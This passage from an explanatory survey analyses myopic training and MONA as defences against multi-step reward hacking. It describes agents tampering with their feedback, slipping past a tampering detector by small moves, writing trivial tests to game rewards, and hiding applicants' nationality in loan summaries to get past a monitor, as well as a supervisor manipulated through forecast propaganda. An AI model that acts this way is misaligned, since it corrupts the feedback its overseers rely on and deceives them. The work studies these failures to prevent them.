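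- From C, triggering earns 10.
- From B, setting up is worth −0.1 + 10 = 9.9.
- From A, setting up is worth −0.1 + 9.9 = 9.8.

No training episode contains two steps of the hack in a row. When the designers later let the agent run without the cut, it performs all three steps.

For this to happen, the agent needs a good estimate of C's value, and if it stores values in a small table, it can learn that estimate only by acting in C. If every episode starts in A and ends after two actions, the agent never learns the trigger's value. But Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states to make the estimates at the cut reliable, and an agent with a neural network may also use similar states to estimate the value of a state where it has never acted. Full myopia avoids this problem because setting γ = 0 multiplies the estimate by zero.

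Their experiments show how well bootstrapping restores a long horizon. In the Hopper task, an agent trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. The agent trained on episodes of 50 steps, which was usually enough to reach one target. When run for 1,000 steps, it reached far more targets than an agent trained without bootstrapping at the time limit. These tasks did not involve reward hacking, but bootstrapping would extend a faulty reward's influence past the cut just as effectively as a correct one's.

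Rewards from beyond the cut can also affect what an agent learns even when the designers add no estimate of later rewards at the time limit. Pardo and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent in a small grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gave a reward of −1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time stayed where it was when both goals were too far away. An agent without this information always headed for the closest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. It averaged over visits to the same squares with different amounts of time left, so it learned to value squares from which it couldn't reach any goal in time.

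The repair agent can make the same mistake. Suppose episodes start equally often in A, B and C and end after two actions, and the agent can't observe how many actions remain. If it sets up whenever it can, half its visits to B come at the start of an episode, when it has time to set up and then trigger, for a total reward of 9.9. In the other half it has come from A, and the episode ends after the second set-up step, which earns −0.1. Setting up in B is therefore worth 4.9 on average, which makes setting up in A look worth −0.1 + 4.9 = 4.8. The agent prefers this to delivering, although no episode that starts in A reaches the trigger.

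A clock would prevent this, because the agent would learn separate values for B with one action left and B with two. Pardo and colleagues note that methods that learn only from complete returns, such as the basic policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, don't have this leak either. In the repair example, such a method would record −0.2 for setting up twice from A. Many other policy-gradient methods use learned value estimates, including PPO, which Pardo and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Designers who rely on a cut therefore have to check what their algorithm adds to the observed rewards.

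M-step myopia also ends its window with an estimate, namely the supervisor's approval, and what that brings back depends on the supervisor's forecasts.

### Selection across episodes

Ending an episode doesn't necessarily reset the world. Suppose each episode of the repair task lasts one action, the next episode starts wherever the last one stopped, and a delivery takes the agent back to A. An agent that learns only from rewards within its own episode delivers every time and earns 3 over three episodes. Now suppose the developers train many such agents and, after every three episodes, copy the ones with the highest totals. If one agent happens to set up twice and then trigger, it earns 9.8 and the developers copy it. Selecting agents by their three-episode totals passes reward between episodes, even though the agent's own training never did.

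Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this experimentally. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| defect | −0.5 | −1 |
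| cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. With γ = 0, the agent should defect, so an agent that cooperates more often than it defects fails the test.

Agents trained with REINFORCE at γ = 0 almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The learners still had γ = 0, but in large populations with short intervals they often learned to cooperate.

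Two mechanisms could explain this, and Krueger and colleagues tested each separately. One is that the outer loop may select for results over a longer period than any learner optimises over. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the summed reward of the last T steps, agents cooperated only if T was greater than 1, as this explanation predicts.

The other mechanism is a correlation between cooperation and higher rewards, which arises because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. In a test of this mechanism using Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs.

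The Q-learning result is fragile. Krueger and colleagues gave these agents an artificial memory of having defected twice in a row and started them in the state that follows cooperation. Without this preparation, the agents always learned to defect. They also couldn't observe their own previous action, so they mixed rewards from both rows of the table. An agent that could see which row it was in would find defecting better in both. As with the repair agent that has no clock, the problem arises because the agent treats different situations as the same.

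Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then benefits the next learner to arrive instead of itself. In most cases this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary γ = 0 training, but with ten learners and selection after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With context swapping, the Q-learning agents also no longer cooperated most of the time.

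Context swapping didn't help in a simulated news service, where each recommendation made a type of user more interested in the recommended topic and also changed how often that type of user came back. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the accuracy of the system's predictions, but it also made the users' interests change faster and further. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting, because the copies diverge and the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong for another.

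In their terms, setting γ to 0 hides an incentive from the learner but leaves it in the environment, where another part of the training process may respond to it. A company that trains several myopic agents and keeps the one with the best monthly results would also be running an outer loop, though probably a weaker one than population-based training, which copies whole sets of parameters many times in a single run. Still, developers are unlikely to stop comparing their systems on long-term results, so this failure may be hard to avoid completely.

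### What isolation would take

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out what a hard cut would require if the agent were extremely capable. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on an offline computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0.

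BoMAI maximises its total reward for the episode, so it is myopic only in the episodic sense and may plan over many steps. But it has no reason to seek power outside the room, because its actions can't affect anything there until the door opens, and by then the episode's rewards are fixed. In a causal influence diagram, no path leads from its actions through the outside world to the rewards it maximises.

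The room doesn't protect the operator, who is inside it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They don't consider this kind of failure dangerous, so they think people could keep adjusting the system until it worked. BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside, but it could cause that damage only through the operator, who can prevent it by doing nothing after leaving.

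A harder problem is that the agent has to believe it is isolated. Its rewards are stored in a computer's memory, and BoMAI might consider what would happen if it tricked the operator into starting a process that later changed them. It might come to believe that its true reward is whatever the memory finally contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits all of the agent's experience as well as the correct one does.

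Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by making BoMAI prefer models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards must track the outside world during the episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model of this kind needs more memory than a correct model that can leave the outside world uncomputed until the episode ends. On this assumption, they prove that BoMAI eventually stops using models that give it a reason to interfere with the outside world, with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired by strengthening the preference.

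The proof doesn't establish when that will happen. For the period before then, the paper offers only informal arguments, mainly that the agent should quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, since it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The paper's evidence for the memory assumption is that, among above-median agents on a public RL leaderboard, memory use grew with the size of the environment. This is weak support, because the assumption is about models of the whole outside world.

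Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent may still behave badly in a situation whose causal diagram has good properties. The same caution applies to MONA's theorem, which describes the incentives in a diagram but not what a trained agent believes about them.

Most agents in practical use are far less isolated than BoMAI. An agent that sends emails or edits shared files affects the outside world from its first action. A hard cut can still help if the supervisor finalizes all the rewards before those effects can influence them. A supervisor who waits for replies before scoring the emails gives up this protection.

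### When the block holds

Shah's rule works under conditions that designers can partly check. With the supervisor's scores taken as given, a cut after k actions prevents training from favouring a longer hack if:

- **The cut is shorter than the shortest hack.** This depends on what a single action can do. If an agent can write and start a program that carries out the whole hack, the hack takes one action.
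- **No estimate of later rewards enters the score.** This excludes bootstrapping at the cut, unless γ is 0, and also the leaks that arise when an agent can't tell how much time is left.
- **Nothing selects for results beyond the cut.** Either the world resets completely between episodes, or nobody chooses between agents on the basis of longer-term results.
- **The early steps don't pay for themselves.** This matters for rolling windows, where the agent can continue after each step. With more than one reward in the window, the designers also have to consider how later choices change the score of the first.

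Farquhar and colleagues also mention that an agent with goals of its own might choose a single action that commits its later selves to a longer plan. Training gives it no incentive to do so, but none of these conditions would stop it.

Designers can inspect their algorithm for bootstrapping and keep records of how they select agents. They would find it much harder to check that the early steps of a hack don't bring enough reward to be worth taking on their own, because they would have to know which steps those are. A hard cut with a full reset makes that check unnecessary, but the agent can then do only work that fits within the cut.

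## Can the supervisor's own forecasts bring the plan back?

Cutting off a trajectory keeps later rewards out of an action's score, but on any task that takes more than one step, the supervisor has to replace those rewards with a forecast. Ngo argues, using the example of an agent that writes novels, that this forecast can bring back a manipulative plan.

### A novel written one paragraph at a time

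Ngo imagines developers who train an agent to write bestselling novels. To stop it from manipulating its supervisor, they let it write only one paragraph at a time, and the supervisor scores each paragraph before the next one exists. He assumes that a single paragraph is too short to manipulate anyone. His argument then runs as follows:

1. The agent plans a novel of N paragraphs. It is a good novel, but taken together the paragraphs contain propaganda in favour of AI.
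2. The agent writes the first paragraph.
3. The supervisor can't tell from one paragraph how good the novel will be, so they predict the other N − 1.
4. The prediction contains the propaganda, and reading it influences the supervisor.
5. The supervisor gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score than they otherwise would have.
6. Training reinforces the thinking that produced the paragraph, including the plan to manipulate the supervisor.

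The discount factor is 0 throughout, so the first paragraph gets no credit for later rewards. But the supervisor's forecast of the propaganda affects the supervisor before the agent has written it.

A supervisor might try to predict only that the novel will contain propaganda, without working out what it says. Ngo answers that the propaganda may be part of what makes the book sell. To find out, the supervisor has to study the propaganda closely enough to understand its effects, which exposes them to it. They can't skip the dangerous passages, because the example assumes that they don't know which passages would manipulate them. Ngo thinks myopia would offer no advantage if they did know.

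The supervisor's forecasts might instead be too vague to reproduce the propaganda. Ngo accepts that the propaganda would then have no effect, but such a supervisor also couldn't reward any other plan that depends on equally fine details. In his view, the forecasts are therefore either detailed enough to manipulate the supervisor or too coarse to train a competitive agent.

The example works only if the supervisor predicts what this particular agent will write. An honest novel and a manipulative one could open with the same paragraph. A supervisor who predicts how a typical novelist would continue must give both openings the same score, so training does not favor the manipulative plan. The scores can differ only if the supervisor knows the agent's habits well, or can read its plan because its thinking counts as part of the action.

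### Does a rocket need more detail than propaganda?

Ngo considers one way out of the dilemma, which is that manipulative plans might be more "brittle" than useful ones. Small errors in the forecast would then spoil the manipulation but leave the supervisor able to judge useful work. He thinks the opposite is more likely, because engineering is generally more brittle than persuasion. If the agent has to build a rocket in a simulation, for example, the supervisor can reward it for making a particular nut or bolt only by predicting that the rocket will need that part months later in simulated time. Ngo considers it pretty unlikely, though not impossible, that forecasts could be precise enough for rockets but too imprecise to recreate manipulation.

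The dilemma depends on this comparison, which is an intuition, not a result. The comparison treats detail as a single quantity, but the two tasks may need different kinds of detail. To judge a bolt, a supervisor needs to know what load it must carry and what thread it must fit. Engineers often set such requirements in advance, so they can judge a part without predicting each later step of the assembly. Propaganda, by contrast, works only if its reader sees it in a persuasive form. A supervisor who reads a forecast that chapter nine will argue for giving AI systems more power learns a good deal about the novel, but is unlikely to be persuaded by the forecast.

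This step in Ngo's argument would therefore be false if supervisors could do most of their forecasting with summaries and specifications, which describe a plan's later steps without reproducing them. Researchers could test this by giving supervisors forecasts at several levels of detail and measuring how quickly, as the detail decreases, the scores become less useful and the supervisors become harder to manipulate. Byrnes's example of the aeroplane designer who asks a supplier about steel bolts partly supports Ngo, because the boss could not have learned from a specification whether that question was worth asking.

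### What the repair agent's supervisor foresees

Some hacks can return through a very coarse forecast. In the repair example, two set-up steps lead from A to C, where the trigger makes a faulty counter show ten finished jobs. Suppose that the supervisor scores each action by its cost or benefit plus the best result they expect to follow:

| What the supervisor believes about the trigger | Score for setting up in A | Score for delivering in A | What a one-step agent does in A |
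|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't foresee it | −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 | 1 | delivers |
| Foresees it and values it correctly at 0 | −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 | 1 | delivers |
| Foresees it and wrongly values it at 10 | −0.1 − 0.1 + 10 = 9.8 | 1 | sets up |

With the third supervisor, the agent only compares two scores in A, yet it takes the first step of a three-step hack. The supervisor has done the planning, and their score of 9.8 is the value ordinary RL would have learned.

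This supervisor doesn't need to know how the trigger works. They only need to expect that setting up leads to ten jobs on the counter, and to trust the counter. Even a faint expectation is enough. If they give this outcome a probability of p and otherwise expect the agent to deliver in B, setting up in A scores

9.8p + 0.9(1 − p)

which is more than 1 once p is above about 1.1%. In Ngo's novel, the forecast has to reproduce the very text that does the harm. Here it only has to get the apparent outcome roughly right and its value wrong, so using summaries and specifications would not protect the supervisor.

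An agent that is already in C may trigger regardless of what the supervisor foresaw earlier. Under MONA, if the counter's reward of 10 counts as immediate, the supervisor would have to give triggering an approval below −9 to make delivering the better choice. The designers could leave out the counter and train on approval alone. The agent in C would then trigger only if the supervisor overrated that action.

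### Scoring after the outcome

The repair agent in the earlier example can learn its hack under semi-myopia, in which the supervisor scores each action after the trajectory is over. Ngo explains this by saying that the supervisor has taken over the algorithm's credit assignment. A supervisor who mistakenly thinks the final state is good gives a high score to every action that led to it. Ordinary RL would pass the same credit back to those actions if only the last one got a high reward.

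The repair agent's supervisor might, for example, wait until the episode ends and then score each action by the total reward from that point on, exactly as a policy-gradient algorithm would. If they had scored the first set-up step in advance, without thinking of the trigger, they would have given it 0.9 instead of 9.8. Waiting for the outcome therefore lets training reinforce a hack that nobody could have predicted.

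A supervisor who reads the whole trajectory may also notice that the last submission was empty and mark it down, but an equally careful supervisor could do the same in ordinary RL. Ngo grants that myopic training forces the supervisor to keep watching, so it might be useful as a commitment device, but he thinks its drawbacks are too great for anyone to adopt it for that reason.

Hindsight does less damage when it is limited. Suppose the repair agent's supervisor saw only the immediate result of each action, as Shah suggested for computer-using agents. They would see the counter jump only when scoring the trigger, so both set-up steps would keep their scores of 0.9. If the supervisor could see two states ahead, the faulty count would also raise the second set-up step's score.

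Designers may still want hindsight, because it can help with single-step hacks. In 2025, Liang and co-authors proposed reducing sycophancy by showing raters a simulated outcome of the AI's action before they score it. A rater who sees flattering advice go wrong in the simulation is less likely to reward it. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal but think that, for future superhuman models, it will be safer to keep outcomes out of the feedback and deal with single-step hacks by other means.

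### Six ways to build approval

Several arrangements fall between a pure forecast and full hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. They expect the agent to earn higher observed rewards as approval depends more on outcomes, with some of those rewards coming from hacks.

1. **The supervisor's own plan.** The supervisor predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves an action if it would help them do so. The repair agent gets 0.9 for setting up, because a supervisor who doesn't know about the trigger would go on to deliver. This is one of the safest options but also the most restrictive, since the agent gets no approval for a good step that the supervisor wouldn't know how to follow up.
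2. **The supervisor's estimate of the action's value.** The supervisor assumes that the agent will continue the task, but doesn't see what it does. This allows plans that the supervisor can judge but couldn't have carried out, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be the right approach. It fails if the supervisor foresees a high score and doesn't see why the score is wrong.
3. **A stronger predictor.** The supervisor asks a prediction market or a research team. The plan now has to make sense only to the predictor, who may not share the supervisor's aims. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises loan applications and must leave out the applicant's nationality. Traders might notice that the agent has hidden the nationality in its summary, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention that the designers wouldn't want this. The supervisor would then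 approve the hack without knowing it.
4. **An outcome that the supervisor produces.** After the agent's action, the supervisor finishes the task in an accurate simulator or in the real environment, and the reward they get determines the approval. This excludes hacks that the supervisor is very unlikely to complete, but not those they might complete without realising it. The agent can therefore gain by taking the first step of a hack and nudging the supervisor towards the rest, as happened in an experiment where a frozen model finished the task.
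5. **A simulated outcome that the agent produces.** The agent itself finishes the task in a simulator. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are similar to those of ordinary RL. Real simulators leave things out, so the agent at least has no incentive to exploit features of the world that the simulator lacks. Designers could get the same protection by using ordinary RL inside the simulator.
6. **The real outcome.** This is the extreme case mentioned earlier, in which MONA becomes equivalent to ordinary RL.

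Ngo suggested something like the fifth option, with his novelist's supervisor running a second copy of the simulation to see how the plan turns out. He admitted that this stretches the meaning of "myopia". Both sides agree that the fifth option brings the plan back, so they disagree mostly about the second and third.

The first option largely avoids the problem of the novel, because a supervisor who imagines finishing the book themselves wouldn't normally add propaganda to manipulate themselves. But the agent learns to write only paragraphs that would improve the supervisor's own novel. Developers who find that too limiting have a reason to choose an option further down the list. Farquhar and colleagues leave the question of which option gives the best balance in realistic settings to future work.

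A reader of their blog post objected to prediction markets for a related reason. Traders may correctly guess that an agent's steps will lead to a good outcome without any of them understanding how. Shah agreed that individual humans would then no longer understand the agent's strategy, and that this understanding had been the point of MONA.

### Feedback that an action can't corrupt

So far, the learning algorithm has received the score the supervisor gave. Decoupled approval, mentioned earlier, is for agents that can tamper with that score. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, including Ngo, develop the method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020).

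Shah explained the problem in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication on alignment research. Suppose a personal assistant program sometimes asks its user how satisfied they are, writes the answer to a file and later learns from that file. If the assistant rewrites the file to show perfect satisfaction, training reinforces the rewriting. Setting γ to 0 doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm reads the file after the action has changed it.

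In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other, which is called the query. The algorithm then reinforces only the query. The feedback that the agent observes is

δ(s, k) + c

where δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true approval of query k in state s, and c is the amount that tampering has added. The value of c depends on the action the agent carried out but not on the query, so on average it raises the scores of all queries equally.

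Suppose that honest work deserves 1 and tampering deserves 0, that tampering adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives, and that the agent chooses each action half the time. The average scores are then:

| Feedback concerns | Work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| the action the agent carried out | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| a separately drawn query | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

The agent learns to tamper when feedback is ordinary, but under decoupled feedback work still scores 1 higher than tampering. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering with decoupled feedback does not change the expected policy-gradient update.

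The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every query's score. The bias would no longer cancel if tampering raised some scores more than others, and if it replaced every score with the same number, the agent would have nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues also assume that the supervisor's approval is accurate. But the supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering. In Shah's example, if the assistant asks about rewriting the file, the supervisor only needs to see that this wouldn't help the user.

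Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change its score by pushing them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
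| Myopic approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL with feedback it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% roughly shows how often tampering happens by accident. Myopia alone accounts for most of the improvement. The agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples but didn't go looking for them, which is what Ngo expected of myopic agents. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering.

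The supervisor in this experiment was unusually good, because the approval came from a Q-network that had learned from the true rewards. Each result is also an average of only two training runs. Shah added that every new episode undid the effects of tampering. If a single act of tampering can do lasting damage, an algorithm that fails to reinforce it afterwards doesn't help much.

Training against a detector worked much less well. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise tampering, and it caught every case when they tested it on a separate ordinary RL agent. But when they used it to penalise an ordinary RL agent during training, that agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

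Decoupling removes the agent's incentive to take an action for the sake of corrupting its own feedback. It doesn't solve the problem in Ngo's example of the novel, where the supervisor misjudges a paragraph by imagining what will follow it. That error depends on the query, so it doesn't cancel out.

### Foreseen and misjudged

Defenders of MONA reply to Ngo that a hack the supervisor can't foresee earns no approval. When Filan raised the example of the novel, Lindner granted that a policy carrying out a multi-step hack could be optimal even under myopic training. But he thought an agent was much less likely to learn it, because Ngo's argument starts with an agent that already plans to mislead its supervisor. Lindner expects the first steps of most hacks to look strange to a supervisor, who will score them lower than sensible steps.

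Filan concluded that the supervisor is safe if they understand either very little or a lot about where an action leads. They have no reason to approve of an action if they don't see that it will lead to a high reward, and they disapprove if they see the reward coming and understand that the agent would get it in a bad way. The dangerous supervisor is one who foresees the good result but not what is wrong with it. The three supervisors in the repair example match these three cases.

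This narrows the problem but doesn't make unforeseen hacks impossible. In the repair example, the agent avoids an unforeseen hack only because setting up carries a penalty of 0.1. Without that penalty, both actions in A would score 1, and the agent would choose between them out of existing habit. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that each step toward a serious multi-step hack might be the one that looks best to people.

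Lindner expects the dangerous middle case to be rare. It requires someone who is very good at predicting the future but doesn't realise that the path there is bad, and he couldn't think of convincing examples apart from prediction markets. Filan offered an example that he called very unrealistic. In it, an AI that makes chemicals finds a mildly neurotoxic one that makes people feel good. Its supervisor imagines taking the chemical, foresees giving it a thumbs up while woozy, and so approves of it now. Training then favours slightly more toxic chemicals. Each small change scores a little higher than the last, so this can happen without a long-term plan.

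Lindner couldn't rule this out, and said the question was how likely it is. He suggested that a forecast offers some protection, because someone who sees a simulation of themselves taking a chemical and then approving of it should be more suspicious than someone who has already taken it. The same may be true of Ngo's novel, whose propaganda has to persuade a supervisor who knows they are reading a forecast. Filan replied that a supervisor who distrusts unusual plans with excellent forecasts will also reject some good business ideas.

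Filan's other example is harder to dismiss. An agent might write a program, set up a company or ask another person to pursue some goal. The supervisor checks that the goal is right and correctly predicts that it will be achieved, but can't foresee how. They approve, and the program, company or person then achieves the goal by doing something the supervisor would have rejected. A rule against approving such arrangements would be difficult to apply because many activities, such as Filan's example of talking with friends, involve something pursuing goals on someone's behalf.

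Lindner answered that this supervisor has in effect approved of anything that produces the right outcome, which brings the outcome reward back into the approval. He called avoiding this the key problem in choosing an approval signal and didn't think his team had a general solution. The problem probably arises in ordinary cases too, because long projects usually involve delegation, and a manager who hires a contractor often knows what the contractor will deliver but very little about how.

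## What have experiments found?

Most of the experimental evidence on MONA comes from the paper that introduced it, which Farquhar and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. They compared ordinary RL and MONA in three small environments. In one, a language model writes tests for its own code. In another, it summarises loan applications and then decides whether to approve them. The third is Camera Dropbox, the grid world in which an agent can block a camera and score twice.

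The researchers planted a multi-step hack in each environment, because hacks in realistic settings take complicated forms that are hard to predict and therefore hard to study. Safety researchers call a deliberately flawed system like this a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. Experiments on it can test whether a training method keeps an agent away from a known hack, but they can't measure how often ordinary RL would lead to hacks that nobody planted.

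Both methods got the same feedback on each step. In the language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues implemented MONA by splitting each finished episode into one-step episodes before the usual policy-gradient update. Developers could add this to existing training code without changing the learning algorithm.

### Writing tests and then code

The coding agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. It worked on short Python problems, such as deciding whether a triangle has two equal sides. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty held-out tests to check whether the agent's code really worked.

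The model could already solve most problems of this kind, which left RL little to improve, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an "incorrect solution". Early in training, when a problem asked for the smaller of two numbers, it wrote code that returned the larger. Farquhar and colleagues believe that the instruction affected the agent's exploration in subtle ways, so the speed at which it found the hack is weak evidence of how quickly a normal coding agent would find it.

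Each episode had two steps. First the agent wrote ten tests, and a frozen copy of the same model rated whether each test was valid and correct. Then the agent wrote the program and received a reward equal to the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The rater had no instruction to check how much of the problem the tests covered, which made the easy-tests hack possible.

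After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but their tests had begun to differ. In one problem, the agents had to write a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary RL agent tested it only on single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences, single letters and a text made only of spaces.

The hack was obvious by about 500 steps. For a list-sorting problem, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA agent kept improving, and its program for the sorting problem called Python's sorting function.

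The researchers trained ten agents with each method. The agents trained with ordinary RL earned more of the reward used in training, but their programs did worse on the held-out tests. Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, so the MONA agents could have learned it, but their training didn't reinforce it.

The reason the MONA agents preferred good tests to trivial ones is less clear. If the rater had judged correctness alone, both would have scored the same, and Filan pointed out that trivial tests are shorter and simpler to write. Lindner replied that the model would tend to write varied tests from the start, and that training would give it no incentive to change. But he thought the main explanation was that the rater favoured fuller tests, despite being instructed to judge correctness. The wording of the instructions may have contributed, because the rater was told to average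 the individual test scores but this average was described as the "overall quality and effectiveness" of the tests.

Lindner's team never ran a version that rewarded only correctness. Lindner considers the imperfect rater a reasonable stand-in for a person who can't judge tests perfectly but has a rough sense that ten identical tests are odd. If he is right, MONA succeeded here partly because the supervisor marked down the first step of the hack slightly.

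The balance between the two rewards also made the hack attractive to ordinary RL. The feedback on the tests had only a tenth of the weight of the feedback on the code. Leaving out the small penalties, the return was

0.1 × rating of the tests + share of the tests passed

An agent that writes good tests with a rating of 1, and then a program that passes seven of the ten, gets a reward of 0.8. Ten copies of a trivial test would get 1.1 with the same rating, or 1 with a rating of 0. The worst possible rating therefore lowered the ordinary agent's reward by only 0.1, the same as failing one test. Giving the rating more weight might have made that agent respond more to the rater's preference for fuller tests. The weight didn't affect which tests the MONA agent preferred, because no later reward competed with the rating.

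MONA doesn't address a simpler hack that takes only the second step, in which the agent writes a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, for some reason more often under ordinary RL, and that the penalty for long code was meant to prevent it. That penalty probably also encouraged the multi-step hack, since code that returns a list unchanged is shorter than code that sorts it.

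### Loan decisions and hidden information

In the loan experiment, the reward favoured a decision rule that the designers didn't want. A program generated the applications and at first accepted everyone whose income was higher than their expenses. It then reversed a random 30% of the decisions and gave each applicant a nationality that matched the final decision. As a result, the "correct" decision matched an applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time.

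The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first summarised the application without giving the nationality. A monitor, a frozen copy of the model, read everything the agent wrote and deducted up to 1 from its reward for direct or indirect references to nationality. In the second step, the agent saw only its own summary and accepted or rejected the applicant. It received a reward of 1 for the "correct" decision and −1 for the other.

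An agent that always goes by cash flow earns an average of

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

which is the best possible result without using nationality. An agent that knows the nationality can earn 1.

Over five runs with each method, MONA agents received a reward of roughly 0.4 and ordinary RL agents received more. Information about nationality must therefore have been passed on, but the monitor detected almost none of it, and its average deductions were below 0.002 for both methods.

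The researchers then changed the nationality in each application and left everything else the same, including the "correct" decision. This greatly reduced the ordinary agents' rewards but did not affect those of the MONA agents. The ordinary agents had learned to signal nationality in their summaries by describing similar finances more or less favourably, a form of steganography (concealing a message in innocent-looking text). Farquhar and colleagues believe they were the first to show steganography emerging from a standard RL set-up for language models, since earlier studies had generally suggested the scheme to the agent or used less standard training.

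They knew that a fair decision-maker could score at most 0.4 because they had generated the data. A real lender wouldn't know this limit and might take a higher score as a sign of better judgement.

One experiment makes the monitor's role less clear. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before RL began, and that this shaped what it tried during training.

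The agent would therefore probably have concealed the information even without a monitor. In their conclusion, Farquhar and colleagues say that current systems can learn to encode their reasoning to defeat monitors, and they advise against combining monitor-like rewards with full-horizon RL unless developers can tolerate such encoding. Their experiment shows a leak that the monitor missed, but it is weak evidence that training against the monitor caused the concealment.

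Under MONA, the monitor's deductions were the only feedback on the summary, and once they were close to zero, the agent had almost nothing left to learn about writing summaries. Its neutral summaries may be close to what the model would have written without any training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent stops slanting its summaries when it gets no credit for the later decision, but much weaker evidence about whether approval can teach an agent to do a difficult first step well.

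### Did the hack really need two steps?

A slanted summary might influence any reader, or it might work only because the same agent has learned how to read it. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and let it make the decisions. They then calculated how much of the agent's reward depended on making the decision itself:

(agent's reward − frozen model's reward) ÷ agent's reward

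For ordinary RL this share was low at first, meaning the slanted summaries worked almost as well on an untrained reader. It rose gradually during training as the agent found a better strategy, in which its summaries and decisions were adapted to each other. This somewhat reduced the frozen model's performance. The researchers describe the early strategy as essentially a single-step hack and the later one as a multi-step hack.

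For MONA, the share was about 50%. The agent earned an average reward of about 0.4, and the frozen model would have earned about 0.2 from the same summaries. The MONA agent did better because its second step had learned to use neutral information well.

MONA prevented both the early strategy and the later one, though the early one needed little coordination. A slanted summary brings no reward until someone makes a decision, and MONA gives the summary no credit for that decision. So in this experiment the protection depended on when the reward arrived, not on how many of the agent's steps had to work together.

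### When a frozen model supplies the approval

Farquhar and colleagues also used the loan environment to test directly what happens when approval depends on outcomes. They replaced the monitor's score with the result of a completed episode. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent still optimised only one step at a time.

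With this arrangement, the agent quickly learned to slant its summaries in a way that led the frozen model to take nationality into account. Swapping the nationalities showed that the decisions again depended on them. This happened even though the arrangement looks safer than ordinary RL, since the agent and a model that never changes can't develop a private code together. It didn't happen when the approval came from the monitor.

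Approximate numbers illustrate the incentive. If neutral summaries lead the frozen model to an average reward of 0.2, it makes the "correct" decision 60% of the time. If slanted summaries raise that rate to 80%, the average reward becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The agent then immediately receives three times as much approval for a slanted summary as for a neutral one.

The experiment shows that automatic scores of this kind can undo the benefit of γ = 0 even in a two-step task with a frozen model. It is also the best experimental support for Ngo's view that a myopic algorithm offers little protection if the supervisor's scores already contain the later reward. But this approval came from an actual decision and its reward, so the experiment did not test Ngo's stronger claim that a supervisor's unaided forecasts would have the same effect.

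### How far ahead can the agent look?

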